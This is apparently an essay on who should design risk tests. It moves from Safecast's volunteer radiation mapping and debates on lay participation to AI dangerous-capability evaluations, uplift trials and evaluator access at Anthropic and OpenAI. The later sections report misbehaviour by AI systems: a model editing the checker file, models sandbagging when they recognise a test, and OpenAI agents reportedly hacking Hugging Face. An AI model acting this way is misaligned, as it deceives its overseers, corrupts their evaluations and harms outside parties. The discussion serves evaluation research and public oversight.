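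Repeated drives reduce the random error. If volunteers take 100 five-second readings at the same place, the typical error of the average falls from 35 per cent to 3.5 per cent. But if their cars block a fifth of the radiation, the average will still be a fifth too low, even after a million readings. Comparing the volunteers' readings with measurements made by a different method can help reveal such errors.

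### Comparing Safecast with the official surveys

The US Department of Energy flew aircraft with radiation detectors over Fukushima soon after the accident. Coletti, Hultquist and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Safecast data*, compared those measurements with Safecast readings from the same period. They worried that volunteers had assembled the sensors with varying skill and might have used them incorrectly. The two datasets were highly correlated, although the official values were generally higher. The researchers concluded that the high correlation alone made Safecast a viable source for detecting and monitoring fallout in an emergency.

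That conclusion is reasonable if the goal is to find out where the fallout went, but a high correlation is little evidence that the readings are the right size. If official readings at four places were 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 2.0 µSv/h, and volunteers measured exactly half of each, the correlation would be perfect. The volunteers would correctly identify the worst place but underestimate the radiation everywhere. Anyone deciding whether a village was below a safety limit would need to correct the readings first.

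The two measurements could both be accurate despite the gap, because they cover different areas. An aircraft's detector receives radiation from a circle of ground hundreds of metres across, including fields and woods beside the road, and rain washes caesium off asphalt more easily than out of soil. A car also shields the volunteers' sensor from some of the radiation.

In *Citizen monitoring during hazards*, Hultquist and Cervone (2018) made a broader comparison, using aerial data that the American and Japanese governments had collected together. They converted the readings to the same units, allowed for natural radiation and corrected for the decay of the caesium. Decay alone would have reduced the dose rate from Fukushima's caesium by more than a third in two years, so a volunteer who measured a field in 2013 should have got a lower reading than the aircraft did in 2011.

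They then matched the readings by location at several levels of detail. The volunteer and government maps showed similar patterns, and the correlations were statistically significant. With millions of readings, even a weak relationship can be statistically significant, so the similar patterns are better evidence than the significance test. Guido Cervone and Carolynne Hultquist later used the American survey to calibrate Safecast readings from 2011 to 2016. Their calibration could correct much of the difference in size.

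These studies are good evidence that volunteers with homemade devices can map fallout. But Cervone and Hultquist worked on all of them, and every study used government aerial surveys as the standard. A comparison by a different team, using calibrated instruments at the same spots as the volunteers' sensors, would better test how accurate each reading was.

### What a map of roads leaves out

Safecast's volunteers chose where to take readings, and they mostly travelled by car. Forests cover about 70 per cent of Fukushima Prefecture, and clean-up crews left most of them alone. If the level were 0.2 µSv/h on roads and in towns and 0.6 in the forests, the average over the whole prefecture would be 0.48. Someone who averaged only road readings would get 0.2, however many readings they had.

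The number of readings also exaggerates how much ground they cover, because a volunteer who drives to work every day measures the same streets each time. Brown and colleagues estimated that about 3,000 people had contributed, but twelve accounts had each uploaded more than a million readings. Researchers can divide the map into squares and average the readings in each one so that frequently measured roads don't dominate, but they still have no data for squares that nobody visited.

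Someone deciding whether to let a child walk to school may find readings from roads more useful than an average that includes remote forest. But the dose a person receives also depends on how much time they spend indoors. Japan's government assumed that people spend eight hours a day outside and that buildings block 60 per cent of the radiation. Under those assumptions, an outdoor reading of 0.30 µSv/h gives about 1.4 millisieverts a year, after subtracting 0.04 µSv/h for natural radiation. Someone who stayed outdoors all year would receive about 2.3 millisieverts.

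Residents who wore personal dosimeters generally received less radiation than the government's formula predicted. Neither the formula nor the map includes radioactive material that people swallow or breathe in. Measuring that requires tests of food, air or the body.

### How officials responded to Safecast

Local authorities were willing to use the volunteers' equipment. From 2012, Safecast worked with the cities of Minamisoma, Koriyama and Tamura to measure radiation road by road, and Japan Post carried Safecast's sensors in Fukushima. The cities wanted independent readings to offer residents alongside the government's. These readings gave people a way to check official figures at a time when many did not trust them.

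Experts became interested too. The International Atomic Energy Agency invited Safecast to speak at a meeting of radiation specialists in Vienna in 2014. In March 2017, workshop participants at the International Centre for Theoretical Physics, an agency-supported institute in Trieste, built bGeigies. Some later sent in data from countries that Safecast had never covered. The US Department of Energy helped pay for the study by Coletti and colleagues, which used the department's survey as its standard.

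Safecast had several advantages over the Louisiana residents who sampled their air. It described itself as neither for nor against nuclear power, and it did not use its readings to accuse a particular company of breaking the law. Officials could welcome the data without having to punish anyone. Its volunteers could also take another reading for almost nothing, while every bucket sample cost hundreds of dollars to analyse.

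There is less evidence that Safecast changed how the Japanese government measured radiation. Researchers at Kyoto University had developed their own car-mounted system, KURAMA, and the government was already using it for road surveys in 2011. The government also continued to base its evacuation and clean-up decisions on its own measurements.

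## What entitles non-experts to a say in the design of a test?

Safecast's readings were good enough to map fallout, but Japan's government had no duty to use them or to let volunteers help plan its own surveys. People who think non-experts are entitled to more usually rely on one of three arguments, which Daniel Fiorino of the US Environmental Protection Agency set out in 1990 and Tickner and Ketelsen (2001) quote in *Democracy And The Precautionary Principle*. The substantive argument is that lay people judge risks at least as well as experts do, so involving them improves decisions. The normative argument is that decisions about risk involve values, and in a democracy the public ought to control those. The instrumental argument is that decisions are more legitimate and work better when lay people help to make them.

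Advocates often use all three grounds together, but each justifies including different people. Suppose a refinery is planning how to monitor the air along its boundary. On substantive grounds it should consult the neighbour who has written down every bad smell for thirty years. On normative grounds it should consult everyone who breathes the air, including people who have never noticed a smell. On instrumental grounds it should consult the residents' group that has hired a lawyer.

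How much participants can change also depends on why the organiser invites them, as Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues explain in *Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance*. An organiser who only wants acceptance has already fixed the goal and will discuss only the details, while one who wants knowledge from participants may let them redefine the problem.

### Do non-experts improve tests?

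Fiorino's substantive claim, that lay people generally judge risks as well as experts do, is stronger than it needs to be. It is enough that some of them know something that would improve the test and that its designers have missed, and that the designers can tell it apart from a mistake. The Cumbrian farmers had such knowledge when they warned that penned hill sheep lose condition. Recognizing such knowledge can be hard. Researchers who heard Mark Harrington's first talk on AIDS trials had to find his good points among a great many errors.

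In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (2025), Nathan Matias and Megan Price apply the substantive argument to AI. Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that analyses data on human rights abuses. They argue that the public can improve five parts of an evaluation: equipoise, measurement, explanation, inference and interpretation.

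The best example in favour of non-experts is about measurement. For years the Chicago police published only their own summaries of complaints against officers. In 2020 a judge ordered them to release the full text, and the Invisible Institute, which had sued for it, organised hundreds of volunteers to read and sort the complaints. The police had listed some incidents under more routine categories, such as improper search, and the volunteers classed them as sexual assault or rape. According to HRDAG's *The Data are Clear*, data scientists then trained a model on the volunteers' categories to sort the rest. A model trained on the police categories would have repeated the police's omissions, however accurately it learned those categories.

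Patients can notice a bad measure too. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* gives the example of judging a medical AI system by whether it lowers the cost of care. Costs also fall when sick people stop going to the doctor, so this measure, like a CD4 count, can improve even when patients' health does not.

The example for inference is a tool that flags families as high-risk for the welfare authorities in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its original evaluation relied on a score called AUC, the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen family that really is high-risk above a randomly chosen one that is not. HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reanalysed the tool and found a bias against Black families that, as Matias and Price point out, the AUC could not reveal.

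An AUC can hide a bias, as in this invented example. Two groups are the same size and have the same share of high-risk families. In group A, the tool gives high-risk families a score of 9 and low-risk families a 6. In group B, it gives them 5 and 2. If you compare every high-risk family with every low-risk one, the tool ranks three-quarters of the pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. But in every error, the tool ranks a low-risk family from group A above a high-risk family from group B. The AUC would still be 0.75 if the same number of errors were spread evenly across the groups.

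This is a good argument for outside scrutiny but weaker evidence for lay participation, because HRDAG and the ACLU employ professional analysts and lawyers.

Participants can help to develop explanations. Matias and Price describe an experiment on the discussion site Reddit in which participants helped to choose the hypotheses, and which produced a theory of how people's fact-checking affects what a recommendation algorithm promotes. Participants can also help to interpret results. In a discussion after the study, they may point out that the website changed something halfway through, the effects of which researchers could otherwise attribute to the experiment.

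Equipoise in medicine usually means genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Matias and Price use the word for a situation in which people who disagree commit to a shared process and accept its result. They cite truth commissions and the rules for allocating donated organs as examples. AIDS researchers and activists had no such agreement in 1993, when they had already seen who died in the ddC trial and argued about which subgroup counted.

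Many scientists worry that participation makes results subjective, or that one community's experience won't apply elsewhere. Matias and Price draw on established participatory research to answer both concerns. The Chicago case also suggests an answer to the first, since the police categories depended on somebody's judgement too. If several volunteers sort each complaint independently, researchers can at least measure how often they agree. On the second concern, Matias and Price argue that AI systems adapt to their social setting, so an evaluation that ignores the setting may not apply elsewhere either. This argument is convincing for a welfare algorithm but less so for a test of whether a model can write working attack code, where the result depends much less on local circumstances.

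Matias and Price drew many of their examples from their own work, and none is a test for dangerous capabilities. The examples show that participation can improve an evaluation, but not how often it does. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a 2026 review of tools for cancer care, found that researchers mostly measured whether people could use the tools and liked them. It found little evidence that participation influenced decisions about safety.

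Even where the substantive argument succeeds, it gives people a say only on matters they know something about. Their claim to a say also weakens once they have taught the designers what they know.

### Do people have a right to decide what affects them?

The main premise of the normative argument is that people are entitled to share in decisions that could seriously affect them, whether or not they have special knowledge. Philosophers call this the all-affected principle. Mary O'Brien, whom Tickner and Ketelsen quote, gives the example of polluted well water. A state agency may call a certain amount of pollution acceptable, but someone who drinks the water may disagree, and the agency can't settle the disagreement by measuring the pollution more carefully.

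The argument also depends on the premise that designing a test involves decisions of this kind. Setting a drug trial's stopping rule is such a decision, but counting the deaths is not, so patients have a claim to a say only in the rule.

*Artificial intelligence and medical research databases* makes a similar argument about the committees that decide which AI researchers may use medical records. If a committee is supposed to serve the public benefit, the public should help decide what counts as a benefit. According to the paper, though, it is unclear what lay members need to know to do the job.

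The principle is hard to apply when a hazard could affect almost everyone. A virus made with the help of an AI model, for example, could reach any country. Fiorino, in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), notes that each participant has less influence as the number of participants grows. Suppose 41 neighbours vote between two sites for an air monitor, and each is equally likely to vote either way. Each has about a one-in-eight chance of casting the deciding vote. With a hundred million voters, the chance is about one in 12,500.

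Many of the people affected can't take part because they don't know they will be affected. Tickner and Ketelsen quote two critics of pesticide policy who imagine that officials could name everyone a pesticide would give cancer. The critics argue that approving the pesticide would then amount to premeditated murder, and that the people named could go to court to stop it. In reality nobody knows the names, so the victims can't organise. People not yet born can't take part at all.

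One way to limit the principle is to give people a say in proportion to their exposure. The residents of Diamond, next to Shell's plant, had a better claim to influence air monitoring there than people in the next county. But when everyone is exposed about equally, nobody has a special claim to take part, so the organisers need a fair way to choose representatives, such as an election or a lottery. The all-affected principle therefore supports public control of a test for dangerous AI capabilities, but it doesn't entitle any particular volunteer to help design it.

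### Is public acceptance a good enough reason?

Some evidence for the instrumental argument comes from disputes over hazardous waste. Fiorino describes a study in which researchers asked residents of five Massachusetts towns what would make them accept a waste facility. Offers of compensation had almost no effect. The proposal to let local officials and citizens carry out regular safety inspections changed attitudes most. Another study found that a community safety board helped win acceptance if it had substantial authority.

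These findings suggest that people are more willing to accept a hazard when they have some control over it, although residents may not act as they say they would in a survey. But acceptance is not evidence that a test is sound, because a company can also gain acceptance with a reassuring test that measures the wrong thing.

The instrumental argument also gives no reason to include people who can't obstruct the work. It would have favoured AIDS patients over the Cumbrian farmers, who had no trial to boycott. An organisation may be wise to invite people who could obstruct it, but their power to do so doesn't entitle them to a say.

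Yet organisers seem to rely on this argument most. Wesselink and colleagues interviewed 43 professionals working on water and wildlife policy in Europe. Most justified participation on instrumental grounds or as a legal requirement. The researchers expect participants' views to have no effect when an organiser only wants to comply with the law. *"Opening up" and "closing down"*, a paper on how societies assess new technologies, warns that organisers can use public participation to justify a decision as easily as they can use expert analysis.

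### The case for leaving tests to specialists

In the 1920s Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who had written propaganda during the First World War, made the classic case against relying on the public. "I cannot find time to do what is expected of me" in democratic theory, he wrote. He thought ordinary people could not follow every public question, and that those who tried depended on second-hand reports and were easy to manipulate. He would have left the substance of most decisions to experts and officials. In his view, the public's job was to make sure these decision-makers followed fair rules, and to use votes, strikes or boycotts to support those who upheld the rules.

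Several of Fiorino's examples support Lippmann. In the 1970s North Carolina used seventeen methods to involve the public in planning for clean water. More than half of the participants represented organised interest groups, and participants were better off than average. Dorothy Nelkin studied disputes over a nuclear power plant in New York and a runway at Boston's airport, and found that people trusted the experts who agreed with them. If the public chooses its experts this way, a public debate about a test may do little to correct anyone's mistakes.

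The philosopher John Dewey replied to Lippmann in 1927. He agreed that experts should carry out the research, but argued that experts who never hear what people need will govern for the benefit of a few. He thought citizens needed to be able to judge how the results bear on their common concerns, even if they couldn't do the research themselves.

Dewey also defined a public differently, as people who organise because a particular problem affects them. This partly answers Lippmann's point about time. Residents of Norco learned about benzene because they lived beside a refinery, and they didn't have to master every other public issue. Dewey's answer works less well for a danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone, because there may be no such group to consult.

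Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, argue that everyone with specialist experience of the matter should contribute to the technical part of a decision, with or without credentials, and that nobody else should. On this view, a hill farmer is an expert on how sheep graze and a physicist is a layperson. They avoid the term "lay expert" because they think it makes expertise sound like something everybody has. They hold that citizens without relevant expertise still have rights in the political part of the decision.

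Collins and Evans acknowledge that politics influences science. The historian Steven Shapin showed that local politics affected what scientists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh concluded about the brain. But that doesn't mean those scientists should have consulted the city's politicians about the brain's structure.

Harry Collins gives a more recent example in an essay on the website AIDSTruth. At the start of this century, South Africa under President Thabo Mbeki denied AIDS drugs to pregnant women with HIV, although the trial of AZT in pregnant women had already shown that the drug protected many babies from infection. Some people defended the policy as a blow against Western imperialism, since nobody could prove beyond doubt that the drugs were safe and effective. Mbeki's election entitled him to set health policy, but it had no bearing on whether AZT worked.

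One objection to Collins and Evans is that people can often tell who the real experts were only after a dispute is over. Collins and Evans respond that governments have to choose whom to listen to while the scientists are still arguing. That is true, but whoever makes the choice has a great deal of power. In the late 1980s, for example, many AIDS researchers would have left Harrington off any list of experts.

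Brian Wynne, who had interviewed the Cumbrian farmers, raises a more basic objection in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (Wynne, 2008). He thinks Collins and Evans misunderstand what most of these disputes are about. In his view, people are usually objecting to the question officials have chosen, not asking to be recognized as experts on it. Collins and Evans would treat that choice as a political matter, but Wynne argues that scientific and political choices develop together, and that officials then present the result as pure science.

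The dispute over Louisiana's yearly benzene averages was of this kind, and no improvement in the chemistry would have settled it.

Wynne is right about choices like this one, which combine a technical judgement with a decision about whose problem matters. His objection doesn't apply to the Mbeki case, where the question was whether a drug worked and a trial had answered it. It also leaves open how far participation should go, the question Collins and Evans set out to settle. A reasonable compromise is to decide who has a say separately for each kind of choice. Specialists, with or without credentials, would decide what the evidence shows, and the people affected would have a say in what the test is meant to find out and which errors would be worse.

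### Four questions about legitimacy

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about anyone who wants a say in the design of a test, including the specialists.

People with relevant knowledge should have a say in the design choices it bears on, and people with something to lose should have a say in the choices that involve values. Someone with neither has no special claim, regardless of their degrees.

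Non-experts who say what patients want should be able to show who chose them, or at least whom they consulted. This matters little if they are offering a fact or an argument that others can check. John James didn't need to represent anyone to point out that Alvan Feinstein had described two kinds of trial. Harrington voted for ddC against his own reading of the evidence, which shows that what someone knows can conflict with their role as a representative. People who can't show whom they represent may still have useful information, but an organiser shouldn't count their vote as the community's.

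If participants could not have changed the outcome, the organiser should not present their attendance as public consent. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026), a proposal for involving minority communities in AI design, points out that participation usually begins after someone else has defined the problem and the criteria for success. An organiser should therefore say at the start which choices are still open, and report afterwards what changed and why other suggestions were not adopted. For citizens' juries, *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* offers a more detailed check, with 14 criteria that organisers can assess from documents, transcripts and a juror questionnaire.

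Are their reasons public? When they are, specialists can correct factual errors and everyone else can see whose interests are involved. The Cambodian sex workers who opposed the tenofovir trial stated their demands openly, so the researchers could answer them. According to Harrington, the researchers who settled saquinavir's dose in a hallway gave the committee only their conclusion. Some reasons for the design of a weapons-related AI test would be dangerous to publish. Someone with access would have to check those reasons on the public's behalf, and the other three questions would apply to that person too.

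## How are AI dangerous-capability evaluations designed, and by whom?

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network. The company's staff begin by writing a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where an AI system would help. They might describe a criminal who can buy stolen passwords but can't find the flaws in the hospital's software. If they imagined a professional gang instead, they would test whether the AI model makes experts faster, and might learn nothing about amateurs.

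The staff then set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company says it will need stronger safeguards. Companies often define this level in words rather than numbers. OpenAI has said it tracks whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, meaning help they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic asks whether a model could "significantly help" someone deploy certain weapons. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize companies for measuring these things so differently that nobody can compare the results. To test for "significant" help, somebody has to choose a number, such as success in six of ten practice attacks, and the word "significant" doesn't specify one.

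Evaluators can't test a model's attack on a real hospital, so they build a practice network with flaws in it. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a proxy task and suggest validating it by checking whether scores on it predict scores on similar tasks. This is sensible, but researchers can run the check only on other safe tasks, so some doubt will remain about how the model would perform in a real attack.

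Next, the staff try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. A model may fail because it refuses to attack anything or lacks the right software, but a determined criminal might get past both problems. The staff therefore switch off its safeguards, give it tools and let it try repeatedly. The number of tries can change the result a great deal. If the model succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. The higher figure is more relevant if a criminal could keep trying unnoticed, and the lower if the first failure would lead to arrest.

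Scoring an evaluation often requires judgment. If a model is asked to repair a program and instead edits the file that checks the repair, an evaluator could count the attempt as a failure, exclude it, or treat it as evidence of skill. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had difficulty scoring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks because the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated some of the model's behaviour.

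Competent people can also disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would automate AI research and so speed up the development of more powerful ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

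Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, add safeguards first, offer it only to selected customers or hold it back.

### What question sets and agent tasks miss

The cheapest evaluations are question sets. A model answers hundreds of questions on virology, for example, and a computer marks the answers. Evaluators can repeat the test on every new model, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it can't capture harm that develops over a long exchange between a person and a model. The questions tend to come from experts who know the right technical terms. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that an amateur may not know what to ask, or may fail to spot a wrong answer.

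Sometimes specialists judge the answers instead. Google asked experts to judge whether two versions of its Gemini AI accurately answered 50 questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Experts can catch subtle mistakes, but judging an answer doesn't test whether someone else could act on it.

In an agent task, the model gets a goal and a computer and works through the steps itself, as it would on the practice hospital network. This is much closer than a quiz to the event people fear. But it measures only what the model can do alone, and a practice network may be easier to attack than a real one with staff watching for intruders. Companies also use red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, red-teamers usually stop once the model produces something harmful, and their reports rarely include what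 the same person could have found with a search engine.

Models can also recognise a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group's work with OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. A model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This makes a low score harder to interpret than a high one. A model that breaks into the practice network can do at least that much, but if it fails, it may lack the skill, the staff may have failed to draw it out, or the model may be hiding it.

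Evaluators who see only the finished model have little chance of telling these explanations apart. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian account of interviews by the news site TechCrunch, describes what some of them want instead. Adam Gleave, head of the research organisation FAR.AI, proposed comparing versions of a model saved at different points in its training to find out when a worrying behaviour first appeared. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research said companies should be able to answer whether a model had ever tried to undermine its own safety training. He said the public currently has to rely on companies to look carefully and report truthfully.

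### Ordinary people as test subjects

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Like a drug trial, it has a treatment group, which gets access to AI, and a comparison group, which has only the internet. Developers and governments worry particularly about how AI could help people without training, so untrained people are often the right subjects.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third arm in which the AI works alone. If the AI does as well alone as people do with its help, those people may just be passing on its answers. They would report the result as the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. A rise from 10 to 50 per cent and a rise from 1 to 5 per cent both give a ratio of five, but the first adds 40 successes per hundred people and the second adds four.

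If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible, but in a small trial it could also be luck. Even if 5 per cent of people would succeed unaided, there is a better than one-in-three chance that nobody in a group of 20 would.

The trial of 153 people mentioned earlier is the largest public one of its kind. Hong and colleagues ran it at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They recruited through universities, social media and community events, and accepted only adults with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main laboratory techniques. Four in five participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so the group did not represent the general public. The researchers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the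 study.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, and included growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. Staff scored both groups' samples together, without knowing which came from people with AI.

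The main endpoint was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on other measures. About 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, against 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

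How worrying the trial looks therefore depends heavily on the choice of endpoint. The result is fairly reassuring if the danger is an amateur who finishes the job in two months, but less so if it is an amateur who has a year and needs help getting started.

The researchers also lowered the threshold for success after the laboratory work, citing experimental constraints. Participants now had to produce only a fifth as much virus as originally required. The researchers made this change before learning who was in which group, which guarded against favouring either one.

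Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the transcripts and found that the models had also often given wrong advice, including about which pieces of DNA to use. A 2026 model gave the right advice.

Researchers can run uplift trials more cheaply on computers, but these trials may involve few people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy for its written questions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience for its coding tasks. Ten people can answer many questions over two months, but the sample of participants is still small.

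The subjects in Cambridge had no say in any of the choices described here, and Hong and colleagues write that "participants were not involved in the study design". The researchers consulted an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which also authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

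### How small a rise is worth detecting?

Before recruiting anyone, the designers of an uplift trial have to decide how large an effect they want to detect. Suppose 10 per cent of amateurs can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, and the designers want to know whether AI raises that share to 20 per cent. They set the usual 5 per cent limit on the risk of mistaking luck for an effect. They also want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

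The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 0.10 and 0.20, and p is their average, 0.15. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The top line is (1.96 × 0.505 + 0.84 × 0.5)², about 1.99. Dividing by 0.1² gives 199 people per group, or 398 in total.

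With 75 participants per group, about the size of the Cambridge trial, the chance of detecting the same doubling is 40 per cent. The one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, which checks only for a benefit from AI, would raise that chance to slightly above 50 per cent. As in drug trials, the number of participants needed rises steeply as the difference gets smaller.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
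|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 10% | 15% | 686 |
| 10% | 11% | about 14,750 |

A statistician can calculate the last column, but choosing which row to use is a judgement about how much risk to tolerate. For a task that leads to minor fraud, a trial that misses any rise smaller than a tripling might be acceptable. If success could start an epidemic, one extra success per hundred attempts might be too many, but nobody is likely to recruit the 29,500 people needed to detect a rise that small and give them two months in a laboratory. The designers have to choose a larger rise and accept that they will probably miss smaller ones. The people who would bear the risk have as much claim to make that choice as the statistician.

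Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is a greater concern in safety trials than raising a false alarm, so the trials should aim for at least 95 per cent power. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent with that power would take 329 people per group. But their example of a smallest effect worth worrying about is a fivefold rise. Detecting a fivefold rise from 10 per cent would take only 32 people per group, and a trial of that size would miss a doubling about four times in five.

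With 75 people per group, the Cambridge researchers expected a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent. The tasks proved much harder than they expected. Only 6.6 per cent of people succeeded using the internet alone, and the researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant roughly 12 per cent succeeding with AI. Their results were compatible with AI making success 2.6 times as likely, or a quarter as likely. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who considers a doubling unacceptable.

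### Who makes the choices

AI developers design most dangerous-capability evaluations. The leading companies write their own safety frameworks, so they choose which dangers to test for and where to set the thresholds, and they can change both later. Government institutes such as Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also design tests, but they have mostly depended on companies' cooperation for access to models before release.

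Companies also bring in outside specialists. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as a new class of professionals who audit systems for the companies that make them. The profession is growing quickly. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

An outside evaluation can still rely heavily on the company that developed the model. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it worked mainly from information Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests itself. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR signed a confidentiality agreement,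 and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

To its credit, METR disclosed these conditions. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that offends a company may still lose access to the company's next model.

### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company permanently. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei promised them the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned publicly, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers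 share AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised evaluators "employee-like access" too.

Outside experts wanted more detail. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that within a week, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for the companies to meet.

Anthropic began in October with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. It adds that Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors when they signed the White House Accord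 on Super Intelligence.

METR spent part of the autumn studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions leave readers unable to check much of METR's reasoning. METR did list the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

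OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's six-week project. OpenAI approves which staff take part and decides whether they get any further access they ask for. It can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

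Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this, but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. The published terms seem to support that conclusion.

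Even if both companies kept all their promises, the new access would go to specialists. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in assessing the capabilities of leading AI models, and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company. Those requirements are reasonable for someone who has to detect a model that hides its abilities, but they are not a reason for the same specialist to decide how large a rise in danger is worth detecting.

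### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use and how they use outside evaluators. It doesn't specify which tests they must run or require them to hire outside evaluators. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

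A year after the law passed, important details of its implementation were still undecided. Singer and colleagues point to questions about which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through reports of AI incidents. They also think California needs to improve its ability to evaluate models. This is pressing because officials have little way to verify a company's claims if they can't test its models themselves or get someone independent to do it.

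Amodei no longer thinks transparency laws are enough, although Anthropic supported them. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 he called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other dangers. He wants a government agency to be able to block a model, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

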